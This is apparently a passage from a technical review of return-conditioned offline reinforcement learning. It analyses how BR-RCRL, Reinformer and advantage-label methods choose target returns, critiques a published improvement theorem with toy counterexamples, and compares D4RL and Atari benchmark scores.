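$$E^\delta(a\mid s)=-\log\beta_\theta(a\mid s)-\log P_\theta(R\ge r_\delta(s)\mid s,a).$$

The last step asks for "at least $r$", whereas an ordinary reward-conditioned policy asks for exactly $r$. It therefore uses the evidence from every bucket at or above the threshold. (Ding and colleagues' formula for the energy adds up only the levels strictly above $r$. That is probably a slip, because nothing lies above the top level.)

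In the two-action example, the behaviour policy earns 100 with probability 0.155 and at least 50 with probability 0.59. With $\delta=0.1$, the rule selects level 100 and the policy goes right with probability 0.77, just as it did with a target of 100. With $\delta=0.2$, level 100 is too unlikely and the rule selects 50. Going left earns at least 50 half the time and going right does so 80% of the time, so the policy goes right with probability

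$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.8}=\frac{0.24}{0.59}\approx0.41.$$

Its average return is 40.7, compared with 52.7 for $\delta=0.1$ and 37.3 for the behaviour policy.

These figures assume the policy samples its action. With $\delta=0.2$, the published search for the lowest-energy action always selects left, because 0.35 is more than 0.24, and the average return drops to 27.5. An agent that always takes the most probable action can therefore do worse than the behaviour policy, even with perfect models and a well-supported target.

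The rule does not subtract collected rewards from a starting target, so a missed reward is not carried forward. If Ding and colleagues' stair-climbing robot makes a bad move, a good return model gives the goal's reward almost no probability, and the target drops to something the robot can still get. The target can also rise when the agent reaches a better state than expected.

$\delta$ determines how rare an outcome can be before the rule excludes it. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' one-step gamble with $\epsilon=0.01$, the lucky return of 1 occurs on 0.5% of visits. With $\delta=0.1$, the rule excludes that return and selects a target of 0.99, and the policy then takes the safe action 99% of the time.

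But the rule excludes high returns that come from rarely taken good actions, as well as those that come from rare luck. If the behaviour policy takes an excellent action only once in a hundred visits, and nothing else earns as much, a threshold of 0.1 means that action's return is never used as the target. Liu and colleagues' small maze gives an idea of how much this can hurt performance, because the 0.90 quantile, which corresponds to $\delta=0.1$, failed there when good trajectories were rare.

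### What staying within the data's support means

Ding and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes two claims about the policy $\pi$ that adaptive inference produces when all the distributions are exact. For episodes of $N$ steps, the first is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\beta(\tau)\big]\le -N\log\delta,$$

where $\tau$ is a whole trajectory and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $\pi$'s trajectories depart from the behaviour policy's. The second claim is that $\pi$'s average return from every state is at least as high as the behaviour policy's.

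The proof of the first claim is short. Both policies act in the same environment, so its transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of $\pi(\tau)$ to $\beta(\tau)$, which leaves only the action probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\beta(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[\log P_\beta(R\ge r_t\mid s_t,a_t)-\log P_\beta(R\ge r_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is at most zero, because no probability exceeds 1. The second probability is at least $\delta$, because the rule sets $r_t$ to meet this bound. Each step therefore adds at most $-\log\delta$.

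It follows that $\pi$ never produces a trajectory that was impossible under the behaviour policy. Ding and colleagues conclude that the bound eliminates the out-of-distribution problem, which is correct in a narrow sense for exact distributions. But with $N=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 2,303 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural), or a factor of $10^{1000}$. An episode that the new policy produces every time could have had a probability of $10^{-1000}$ under the behaviour policy, and no dataset would contain anything like it. Staying within the behaviour policy's support also rules out little when actions are continuous, since a Gaussian action model gives every action a positive density.

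The actual divergence may be far below the limit. In the two-action example with $\delta=0.1$, it is 0.48 nats for the single step, against a limit of 2.30, and it is close to zero where actions barely affect the return. But small departures add up over an episode and can bring the agent to states that the log rarely or never contains. The program then has to estimate $P(R\mid s)$ with a network trained on little or no data from those states. If the network is too optimistic there, it would produce an unreachable target, which is the failure that adaptive inference is supposed to prevent.

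Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 2 contains the factor $C/\alpha$, where $C$ measures occupancy mismatch and $\alpha$ measures return coverage. The theorem covers exact targets with a countdown, so it applies to adaptive inference only by analogy. Adaptive inference keeps the counterpart of $\alpha$ at $\delta$ or higher, but it doesn't control the counterpart of $C$, which can still grow by a factor of $1/\delta$ at every step.

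### A gamble that breaks the improvement claim

The second claim in Theorem 1 is false when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an agent chooses once between action A, which gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, and action B, which always gives 5. The behaviour policy picks each half the time, so its average reward is $0.5\times3+0.5\times5=4$.

A return of 10 occurs with probability 0.15, so with $\delta=0.1$ adaptive inference selects 10 as the target. Only A has ever produced that return, so the policy always takes A. It then averages 3, which is less than the behaviour policy's average and much less than the 5 available from B. The first claim easily holds, since the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

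Ding and colleagues derive the second claim from a chain of two inequalities:

$$V^{\pi}(s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[R\mid R\ge r_\delta(s),\,s\big]\;\ge\;V^\beta(s),$$

where $V$ is the average return from $s$ under each policy. They prove the right-hand inequality, and it always holds: leaving out the lowest outcomes can't reduce an average. They give no argument for the left-hand one, and in the gamble it says that 3 is at least 10.

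The middle quantity is the average return on the visits that turned out well. Selecting these visits favours both good actions by the behaviour policy and good luck afterwards, but the new policy can copy only the actions. In a one-step problem without randomness, a given action always produces the same return, so copying the actions is enough and the left-hand inequality becomes an equality.

The policy does get better at reaching the return it was asked for, winning 10 on 30% of tries, up from 15%. This agrees with Russo's result that exact conditioning never lowers the probability of success, but here the average return falls as that probability rises.

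A larger $\delta$ helps in this gamble. With $\delta=0.2$, the rule selects a target of 5, the policy takes B 77% of the time, and the average return is 4.54. But if A wins with probability 0.45, a return of 10 is likely enough for the rule to select it even with $\delta=0.2$. The policy then always takes A and averages 4.5, while the behaviour policy averages 4.75. The return distribution at a state doesn't show whether its upper end comes from better actions or from luck, so no setting of $\delta$ is safe without some knowledge of the environment.

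### Other rules for setting the number

The simplest safeguard is to cap the target at the highest return in the dataset. This prevents the most extreme requests, but the same cap applies in every state. In a maze described in *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng et al., 2024), one logged trajectory leaves the start and misses the goal, while another begins elsewhere, crosses the first one's path and reaches the goal for a reward of 1. The cap allows a target of 1 at the start, although no logged trajectory earned 1 from there. Zhuang and colleagues point out that the agent might then walk onto a nearby square with a reward of −1. A single lucky episode can also set the cap, and the cap rules out any attempt to exceed the best return in the data.

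Kumar and colleagues draw targets from a distribution. Their agent gathers its own data, and they look for the distribution of trajectories and returns with the highest average return that stays within a fixed divergence of the one that generated the data. The solution multiplies the old probabilities by an exponential factor, and it separates into two parts:

$$p^*(\tau\mid R)=p(\tau\mid R),\qquad p^*(R)\propto p(R)\,e^{R/\eta},$$

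where a smaller $\eta$ makes the shift towards high returns stronger. The first part says to imitate what led to each return, which is the ordinary training step. The second says to request high returns more often than they occurred.

If the old returns follow a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new ones follow a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and mean $m+\sigma^2/\eta$. With $m=50$, $\sigma=10$ and $\eta=20$, the mean rises to 55. In practice, Kumar and colleagues fit a Gaussian and update it with a smoothed maximum of the values seen so far. When conditioning on returns, they draw one target per episode.

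The exact formula for $p^*(R)$ gives no probability to a return that never occurred, but a fitted Gaussian has no upper limit and sometimes produces one. This is useful for an agent that can try for that return and learn from the result, but it is a disadvantage when the log is fixed. Kumar and colleagues also ignore the state for simplicity, which is another disadvantage with a fixed log. Their derivation has the same gap as Theorem 1. Lucky transitions are more common than usual among high-return trajectories, but the fitted policy will encounter them only at their usual rate when it acts in the environment.

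*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) uses a similar exponential factor but applies it at each step, with a return distribution that the model predicts from what has happened so far. (As *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains, this model learns to predict returns and rewards alongside actions.) The idea is to assume that an expert is more likely to be playing when the return is high, and then to apply Bayes' rule:

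$$P(R\mid\text{expert},\text{history})\;\propto\;P_\theta(R\mid\text{history})\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right).$$

The program draws a return from this distribution and then an action given that return. With $\kappa=0$ it imitates the data, and larger values of $\kappa$ favour higher returns. The highest return level gains a factor of $e^\kappa$ over the lowest, so with $\kappa=10$ the program is as likely to draw the highest level as the lowest even if the highest is 22,000 times rarer in the data.

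Unlike adaptive inference, this rule has no cut-off. In the two-action example with the nearly empty bucket for 150 (0.0002 after left, 0.0001 after right), the rule with $\kappa=10$ selects 150 as the target on about 2.7% of draws. If every state were like this one, an episode of 1,000 steps would contain about 27 meaningless targets. Adaptive inference with $\delta=0.1$ would select none. But a cut-off also excludes rare, genuine successes, which the exponential factor still allows as targets.

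### Predicting the best supported return

Zhuang and colleagues train their model, Reinformer, to predict the target as well as the action. It is a transformer like Decision Transformer, but it reads the state before the return, so that it can predict a return from the state and then an action from both. The loss for the return is *expectile regression*, a lopsided version of squared error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|m-\mathbb{1}(\Delta<0)\big|\,\Delta^2\Big],\qquad \Delta=R-\hat R,$$

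where $R$ is the logged return-to-go, $\hat R$ is the prediction, and $\mathbb{1}(\Delta<0)$ is 1 when the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. Predictions that are too low count with weight $m$ and those that are too high with weight $1-m$. With $m=0.5$ the best prediction is the mean. Zhuang and colleagues prove that as $m$ approaches 1, it rises to the highest return in the data for that history and never passes it.

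They conclude that the predicted target can't be out of distribution. That doesn't quite follow, because a target below the maximum return may still be a return that never occurs in the data. In the two-action example, where the only returns are 0, 50 and 100, the best prediction is 72 for $m=0.9$ and 96 for $m=0.99$. A network can interpolate across such gaps when returns vary smoothly, but a target of 0.72 has no clear meaning in a task where the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't.

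In the maze, Zhuang and colleagues want the model to predict 0 at the start and 1 where the paths cross, so that the schedule joins the two trajectories. But their theorem concerns the best return *given the history*, and every logged history that began at the start ended in failure, so the correct prediction at the crossing is still 0. The schedule works only if the model is given a short history or doesn't use information about where the trajectory began.

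This may partly explain Reinformer's modest results on AntMaze. On the two medium mazes, where the data contain no complete route from start to goal, Reinformer scored 13.2 and 10.6 out of 100. Decision Transformer scored below 1, and implicit Q-learning scored 78.5 and 83.5. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, Reinformer's total was 709, compared with 673 for Decision Transformer and 693 for implicit Q-learning.

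Zhuang and colleagues also compared two ways of setting the target in Reinformer, their own method. Predicting the target at every step gave scores 19% higher than starting from the dataset's maximum on the two AntMaze datasets with complete routes, and 70% higher on the two without. This comparison is better evidence for the rule than the one with Decision Transformer, which differs from Reinformer in other ways too.

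Larger values of $m$ usually helped, but 0.999 sometimes reduced performance, perhaps because the model fitted a few extreme returns. On HalfCheetah medium, the predictions matched the returns the agent later achieved, except at $m=0.999$, where they were too high. In one run of a kitchen task, the predicted return also stayed high to the end, even though the agent completed only half of the subtasks.

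In the gamble, expectile regression with $m=0.99$ gives a target of 9.6, and only A's wins have returns near that. Learned values avoid this problem. *Rethinking Decision Transformer via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits the work between a high-level policy, which proposes a prompt for the current state, and a low-level policy, which acts on that prompt. Its method, Autotuned Decision Transformer, takes its values from implicit Q-learning, according to *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

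Implicit Q-learning also uses expectile regression, but only to compare actions. It fits each action's value with ordinary squared error, which averages over what happens next. In the gamble, A's value is 3 and B's is 5, so the best value is 5, and A's lucky wins don't raise it. However, the method depends on dynamic programming, which reward-conditioned policies were meant to avoid, and an error in the value estimates becomes an error in the target.

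Lin and colleagues also show a limit that applies to every rule in this group. In a toy problem with a single state, the reward for action $a$ is $1-a^2$, and the data contain only actions with $|a|>0.5$. The best action is 0, which earns 1, while every action in the data earns less than 0.75. Decision Transformer didn't get beyond the actions it had seen, even when its target was predicted. Lin and colleagues got beyond them by training a network to estimate each action's value and then moving the action in the direction that raised the estimate. Choosing a supported target makes a policy safer to use, but it means giving up the original hope of earning more than the data contain by asking for more.

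### Asking for "better than average"

Another solution is to condition the policy on a binary label instead of an amount of reward. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) label each logged action 1 if its advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ (the action's average return minus the state's) is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. They train the policy with these labels as input and always set the label to 1 when running it.

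The label 1 can be achieved at every state, whereas a target return may be out of reach. The advantages at any state average zero under the behaviour policy, so they can't all be negative, and at least one action that the behaviour policy sometimes takes has the label 1. This guarantee is only approximate when the advantages are estimated, but the label still appears throughout the training data.

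Frans and colleagues also prove that the policy improves on the behaviour policy, and their argument allows for randomness. They consider any policy of the form $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\beta(a\mid s)\,f(A(s,a))$, where the weight $f$ is bounded, never negative and never decreases as the advantage rises. Two quantities that both rise with the advantage can't be negatively correlated, so at each state

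$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[f(A)\,Q\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[f(A)\big]\;\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[Q\big].$$

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}_\beta[f(A)]$ shows that taking one action from $\pi$ and then returning to the behaviour policy is at least as good as following the behaviour policy throughout. By a standard theorem, following $\pi$ for the whole episode is also at least as good.

This result also shows when Ding and colleagues' improvement claim is true. Adaptive inference weights each action by its probability of reaching the threshold. In the gamble, that weight is 0.3 for A and 0 for B, although B has the higher average return. The weight therefore falls as the advantage rises, and the theorem doesn't apply. The improvement is guaranteed if, at every state, actions with higher average returns are at least as likely to reach the threshold. This condition always holds when the return is 1 for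 success and 0 for failure.

How the advantage is estimated matters a great deal. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues computed it by subtracting a learned state value from the return the agent actually got. In the gamble, where the state's value is 4, this gives A an advantage of +6 when it wins and −4 when it loses, and gives B +1. Asking for an advantage of +6 always selects A, so a numerical advantage computed this way brings back the same problem. Labelling advantages only as positive or negative reduces the problem, because +1 and +6 get the same label. The table shows average returns in the two toy problems when all distributions are exact and the policy draws its actions at random.

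| What the policy is asked for | Two-action example | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (behaviour policy) | 37.3 | 4.0 |
| Highest return in the data | 52.7 | 3.0 |
| Adaptive inference, $\delta=0.1$ | 52.7 | 3.0 |
| Adaptive inference, $\delta=0.2$ | 40.7 | 4.5 |
| Exponential factor, $\kappa=10$ | 52.4 | 3.0 |
| Positive label from single returns | 40.7 | 4.5 |
| Positive label from true advantages | 60.0 | 5.0 |

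The last row is the best possible result in both problems, but only because each has two actions and the label singles out the better one. With many actions, an action barely better than average would get the same label as the best one, so the policy would spread its choices over everything above average. In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues also propose using dynamic programming to replace returns with advantages in Decision Transformer, because return-conditioning is vulnerable to randomness in the environment.

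### Strengthening the label

A policy that only asks for "above average" might settle for a small improvement. Frans and colleagues use *guidance* to ask for more. Their policy generates an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. During training they hide the label 10% of the time, so the same network learns both plain imitation and the labelled policy. At each refinement step they combine the two outputs,

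$$v=(1-w)\,v_{\text{no label}}+w\,v_{\text{label }1}.$$

Setting $w=0$ gives imitation, and $w=1$ gives ordinary conditioning. Setting $w>1$ extrapolates beyond the labelled policy, away from imitation.

In theory, $w$ should make no difference for a label that is only 0 or 1, because raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that increasing $w$ still improved performance in practice. They tried values of $w$ from 1 to 3 for each task, using the same value function as for the competing methods. On one simulated task in which a robot arm fits a square nut onto a peg, their method succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 16% for a weighted form of imitation with the same type of policy. On one of the ant mazes, however, another method reached 38% and theirs 19%.

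In related tests that used goals instead of labels, performance sometimes fell when $w$ was too large, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. Guidance above 1 therefore brings back a version of the original difficulty, since no training example shows what $w=3$ should do and the user has to find a good value by running the policy. It still has an advantage over a target return, because $w=1$ is always a supported setting.

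Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) preferred to change the label. Their report $\pi^*_{0.6}$ describes Physical Intelligence's robot model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They add the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to its input. They found that strong guidance can push actions to the edge of the possible range and make the robot move aggressively, much as an extreme target can drive an ordinary network's motor commands to their limits. So they mostly leave $w$ at 1 and set each task's threshold at the 30th percentile of the value function's predictions for that task. With a higher threshold, fewer actions are labelled positive, but the training data still contain examples of them.

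The value function resembles BR-RCRL's return model, since it learns from complete logged returns to predict a distribution over 201 return buckets. The reward is −1 per time step with a large penalty for failure, so a positive advantage means roughly that the robot got closer to finishing than expected. Amin and colleagues estimate the advantage from the rewards over several steps plus the predicted value of the state that follows. Luck during those steps can still affect the label, but later luck affects it less because the prediction averages over later outcomes. They also label every human correction as positive, assuming that experts always correct the robot well.

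They then alternate between running the robot and retraining. For folding varied laundry and making espresso, adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved failures. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

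The main results also reflect new data and human corrections, so they don't measure the effect of the label alone. A more direct comparison, on the T-shirts-and-shorts task, used the same data with two standard ways of improving a policy, weighted imitation and PPO (a common online algorithm). Both completed far fewer items per hour. Amin and colleagues didn't test a version that conditions on returns.

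With a label, the user can no longer choose a performance level, so this approach wouldn't suit the designer who wants a game opponent of a set strength. The improvement is also relative to whoever produced the data. Amin and colleagues improve the policy further by repeating the process, because "positive" marks a higher standard once the data include the improved robot's attempts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this cycle as a practical alternative to constant online updates for large robot models, partly because engineers can test each new version before collecting more data. Someone with a fixed log and no robot to run can complete only the first round.

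## What the experiments on the Bayesian method show

Ding and colleagues tested BR-RCRL on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets and on four Atari games. Each Atari dataset contains five million steps, a tenth of what an online agent experienced while learning the game. They trained each model with five random seeds and ran ten episodes per test. They copied the scores for most competing methods from the original papers, but not for Decision Transformer on Atari, because its published scores came from only 1% of the data.

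### Scores on the robots and the games

| Method | Average over nine locomotion datasets |
|---|---|
| BR-RCRL | 83.2 |
| Decision Diffuser | 81.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 78.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 77.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 77.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| Imitation of the top 10% of episodes | 74.0 |
| RvS | 71.7 |
| Imitation of all episodes | 51.9 |

Decision Diffuser uses a diffusion model conditioned on the return, and Trajectory Transformer models whole trajectories. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning both rely on dynamic programming.

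BR-RCRL has the highest score on the three medium-expert datasets and is within one standard deviation of the best method on the other six. Its overall lead over Decision Diffuser is small, and Decision Diffuser scores higher on four of the nine datasets, including all three medium ones. Its overall lead over Decision Transformer is 8.5 points, or 11%, and nearly half of that comes from the medium-replay datasets.

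These leads are uncertain because they rely on copied scores. On Walker2d medium-replay, Ding and colleagues report 66.6 for Decision Transformer and 80.6 for BR-RCRL. Yang and Zhang list 79.4 for Decision Transformer there, although their other eight scores for it match Ding and colleagues'. Nguyen and colleagues got 53.4 for it when they set the target to an expert's return. BR-RCRL's lead on this dataset is therefore about 1 to 27 points, depending on which Decision Transformer score is right.

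Imitating only the best episodes may also be a stronger competitor than the table suggests. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a small feedforward network on the top tenth of episodes in each dataset and got an average score of 78.2. They had moved all of each episode's reward to its last step, but this doesn't change the episode's total or, therefore, which episodes are in the top tenth. BR-RCRL leads this baseline by 5 points, and more than a third of that lead comes from Hopper medium.

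The Atari scores use a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player.

| Game | BR-RCRL | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1239.2 ± 104.2 | 293.6 | 889.0 | 136.5 |
| Q*bert | 117.4 ± 13.5 | 60.1 | 103.0 | 38.3 |
| Pong | 138.0 ± 2.2 | 113.0 | 130.7 | 1.9 |
| Seaquest | 7.1 ± 3.1 | 7.2 | 17.9 | 1.6 |

BR-RCRL beats Decision Transformer by a wide margin on Breakout and Q\*bert, but on Seaquest it does no better and is far below human level. Ding and colleagues suggest that Seaquest's rules are complex and that the 10% dataset contains only low rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three dynamic-programming methods in their comparison scored between 14.5 and 19.2. The discount factor of 0.95 may also have hurt performance, because the player has to stop shooting to surface for air, and a discount that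 steep gives little weight to the later payoff. Ding and colleagues did not test other discount factors.

### Separating the model from the target rule

BR-RCRL differs from an ordinary reward-conditioned policy in how it represents the policy and how it chooses the target. Ding and colleagues report enough variants on Walker2d to roughly separate the effects of these two changes.

| Model | Target rule | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert |
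|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reparameterisation | Not stated | 67.1 | 75.4 | 109.1 |
| BR-RCRL | Dataset's maximum at every step | 69.4 | 77.3 | 110.2 |
| BR-RCRL | Dataset's maximum, counted down | 72.2 | 78.1 | 109.6 |
| BR-RCRL | Adaptive inference | 80.6 | 82.3 | 111.0 |

The total gain on medium-replay is 13.5 points. How much of it comes from the reparameterisation depends on which target rule the variant scoring 67.1 used, and the paper doesn't say. That variant has no return model, so it cannot have used adaptive inference as published. Ding and colleagues describe it as an ordinary reward-conditioned policy that performs about as well as Decision Transformer, which suggests it used the usual countdown. In that case, the reparameterisation adds 5.1 points and adaptive inference 8.4. If the variant instead kept its target at the maximum, the reparameterisation adds only 2.3 points and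 the change of target rule 11.2. Choosing reachable targets therefore accounts for 62% of the gain in the first case and 83% in the second.

The smaller of the two estimates of the reparameterisation's effect could be due to chance, since the full model's score on this dataset has a standard deviation of 2.5 across training runs. Ding and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for the variants. The split is similar on the medium dataset, where the target rule accounts for 4.2 to 5.0 of the 6.9 points gained. On the medium-expert dataset, the total gain is only 1.9 points.

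Ding and colleagues didn't test an ordinary policy with adaptively chosen targets, a comparison that would show whether the Bayesian policy is needed. An ordinary policy could get the return estimates that adaptive inference needs from a separate network, much as Reinformer predicts its own targets. Adaptive inference also conditions on a return of at least a given level instead of exactly that level, and Ding and colleagues didn't test this change separately.

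The discount factor complicates the comparison between target rules. A robot that walks steadily has nearly the same discounted return-to-go for the first 700 of 1,000 steps, so a fixed target is less unreasonable here than it would be with undiscounted returns. Discounting also means that a correct countdown has to divide by the discount factor after each subtraction, $R_{t+1}=(R_t-r_t)/0.99$. Ding and colleagues mention only the subtraction. For a robot earning 4 per step, subtraction alone would reduce a target of 400 to zero in 100 steps and leave it there for the rest of the episode. Given the score of 72.2, they probably didn't do this, but the paper is unclear on this point.

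### The other ablations

Without the loss on returns, $\mathcal L_1$, the score on Walker2d medium-replay falls from 80.6 to 72.3. On medium it falls to 79.5 and on medium-expert to 108.9. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that $\mathcal L_1$ counters RTG independence. (They write that the model "with" this loss tends to ignore the return, but presumably mean "without".) Removing $\mathcal L_1$ could also lower the score by making the return probabilities that adaptive inference uses to set its targets less accurate, even if the policy for any given target were just as good. Running both versions with the same fixed target would separate the two effects.

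The source of the decoy actions matters less. Drawing them uniformly from the allowed range instead of from the action model gives 77.1 on medium-replay, 80.6 on medium and 110.3 on medium-expert. Ding and colleagues explain that most uniformly drawn actions are far from sensible ones, especially when actions have many dimensions.

They also varied the threshold $\delta$ on Walker2d medium-replay and Breakout. Lower values, which mean higher targets, consistently improved the score. They warn that a value too close to zero could bring back unsupported targets, but the results show no drop in score, so it isn't known how low a user can safely set $\delta$.

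These benchmarks also favour a low threshold. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) classify the D4RL and Atari tasks as deterministic in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. High returns in these tasks come mostly from good actions rather than luck, so the experiments do not test the case where adaptive inference can do worse than the behaviour policy.

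### Requested and obtained returns

Ding and colleagues plot the target return against the observed return on four Walker2d datasets, one of which contains only expert data. The target usually starts between 250 and 300, in discounted units, because the robot is still standing. It rises once the robot reaches states that led to higher returns in the data. The observed return is generally close to the target, and most mismatches occur near the end of an episode.

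Some of the late targets are too low, which Ding and colleagues attribute to a return model that was trained on the poor episodes in medium-replay. Others are too high because the episode stops at its maximum length while the robot is still walking well. The state doesn't include elapsed time, so the return model cannot predict the cut-off.

The plot is good evidence that the return model makes accurate predictions in the states the agent visits, but not that the target controls the behaviour. The program computes the target from the state, so a robot that is walking well would get a high target and then earn a high return even if the policy ignored the target. A target sweep would test for control, but the paper doesn't include one for BR-RCRL.

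### Training without the low-return episodes

The direct evidence for RTG independence comes from the medium-replay datasets. Ding and colleagues ranked the episodes by return and trained both methods separately on all the episodes, the top half, and the top fifth.

| Method and training episodes | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, all | 36.0 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 59.6 |
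| Decision Transformer, top 50% | 37.2 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 60.0 |
| Decision Transformer, top 20% | 36.5 | 77.1 | 66.2 | 59.9 |
| BR-RCRL, all | 42.3 | 98.3 | 80.6 | 73.7 |
| BR-RCRL, top 50% | 40.5 | 94.1 | 76.4 | 70.3 |
| BR-RCRL, top 20% | 38.1 | 90.3 | 73.2 | 67.2 |

Decision Transformer's scores barely change when low-return episodes are deleted, and Ding and colleagues conclude that it learns nothing about high targets from those episodes. They may be right, but a perfect reward-conditioned policy would give the same result. When the data contain the target return, the ideal policy depends only on the visits to a state that earned that return, so deleting the other visits changes nothing. The result would indicate a fault in the network only if the deleted episodes contained something useful that the remaining ones lacked.

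The top fifth of the episodes may have been enough for training. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) lists 202 episodes in HalfCheetah medium-replay, 2,041 in Hopper's version and 1,093 in Walker2d's, so the top fifth contains about 40, 408 and 219. Bhargava and colleagues ran a similar test, averaged over the same three robots, and included smaller fractions. Decision Transformer needed about 20% of the data to reach its best score, and adding the rest never made it worse. They see this as a strength and suggest that the return input probably lets the model tell good episodes from bad ones. The same flat curve has thus been interpreted both as a defect and as robustness. The improvement up to 20% is also mild evidence against strict independence, because episodes just below the very best helped.

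Omori and colleagues argue that when the reward comes only at the end of an episode, the return input merely marks which training episodes are good, so Decision Transformer should end up close to imitating the good ones. Ding and colleagues' results fit this account closely, even though the rewards in their experiments come at every step. Imitating the top tenth of episodes averages 59.7 on these three datasets, and Decision Transformer averages between 59.6 and 60.0 at every cut.

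When Omori and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on only the top tenth of the data, its average score over all nine datasets fell from 75.4 to 72.9. They take this as a sign that it can also learn from poor episodes. But most of the drop comes from HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the score has a standard deviation of 20 across five runs. On the medium-replay datasets, the average rose slightly, from 58.8 to 60.5.

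A model that ignored its target could also be insensitive to the cut, if it could infer what to do from the recent history. This is unlikely on Hopper and Walker2d, where imitating all episodes scores 18.1 and 26.0, against 77.3 and 65.5 for Decision Transformer, and an imitator should improve a lot when the bad episodes are removed. It remains possible on HalfCheetah, where imitation scores 36.6 and Decision Transformer 36.0. Yang and Zhang's target sweeps support this distinction. Decision Transformer's return-alignment error on medium-replay data is 11.4 for Hopper and 18.7 for Walker2d, but 30.9 for HalfCheetah, about what a constant policy would get.

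BR-RCRL's average falls by 6.5 points when the lower four fifths of the data are removed, so those episodes do help. They may do so as Ding and colleagues intend, by improving the estimate of which actions lead to high returns. They may instead help the program choose its targets. Low-return episodes contain most of the examples of a robot about to fall, and without them the return model could overestimate what is achievable from such states and set targets that are out of reach. Repeating the test with a fixed target would distinguish between these two explanations.

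With only the top fifth of episodes by return, BR-RCRL leads Decision Transformer by 7.3 points, compared with 14.1 on the full data. About half of its lead therefore does not depend on low-return episodes. A sharper test of RTG independence would keep only a few high-return episodes and then add low-return ones, because the Bayesian model is supposed to help when good examples are scarce.

### Does any score go beyond the data?

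*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* also lists the best raw return in each dataset, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reference returns needed to normalise them. For HalfCheetah medium, the best episode earned 5,309, a random policy earns −280 and the reference expert earns 12,135, so the best episode scores

$$100\times\frac{5309+280}{12135+280}=45.0.$$

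In the medium-expert dataset, the best return comes from the expert half. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) lists normalised maxima for five of the other datasets, which match those below after rounding.

| Dataset | Best episode in the data | BR-RCRL's average | Imitation of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 45.0 | 48.6 ± 1.1 | 42.5 |
| Hopper medium | 99.6 | 78.0 ± 1.3 | 56.9 |
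| Walker2d medium | 92.0 | 82.3 ± 1.7 | 75.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 42.4 | 42.3 ± 3.3 | 40.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 98.7 | 98.3 ± 2.6 | 75.9 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 90.0 | 80.6 ± 2.5 | 62.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 92.9 | 95.2 ± 0.8 | 92.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 116.1 | 112.9 ± 0.9 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 109.1 | 111.0 ± 0.4 | 109.0 |

BR-RCRL's average is above the best logged episode on three datasets and roughly equal to it on two. The result on Hopper medium-replay is an achievement, because the average logged episode there scores only 15. But on two of the three datasets where BR-RCRL is ahead, the margin is about 2 points. D4RL has several releases whose medium-replay sets differ in size, and Ding and colleagues don't say which one they used, so margins this small are not reliable.

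A policy can also slightly exceed the best return in the data without a high target. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that generated the data, chooses its actions partly at random, and a policy that always picks the most probable action avoids that noise. Imitating the top tenth of episodes already matches the best episode on two of the medium-expert datasets.

HalfCheetah medium is the clearest case, with a score of 48.6 against 45.0 for the best logged episode. Plain imitation scores 42.6 there, so removing noise is probably not enough to explain the result. One possible explanation is the discount factor of 0.99, which makes the modelled return depend mostly on the next 100 or so steps. The logged agent may have run faster over some 100-step stretches than its average speed in any full episode of 1,000 steps. A policy that repeatedly requests the returns of those stretches could beat every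 logged episode without requesting a return absent from the data. Methods that take no target return also exceed the logged maximum here, with implicit Q-learning, for example, scoring 47.4.

No reported BR-RCRL run conditions on a return above the dataset's maximum. Adaptive inference is designed to avoid such returns, and the two alternative rules start at the maximum. The experiments therefore show that the method can perform well when conditioned on returns that the data support, but they don't test how the Bayesian policy responds to a return that the data lack.

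### Replication and later use

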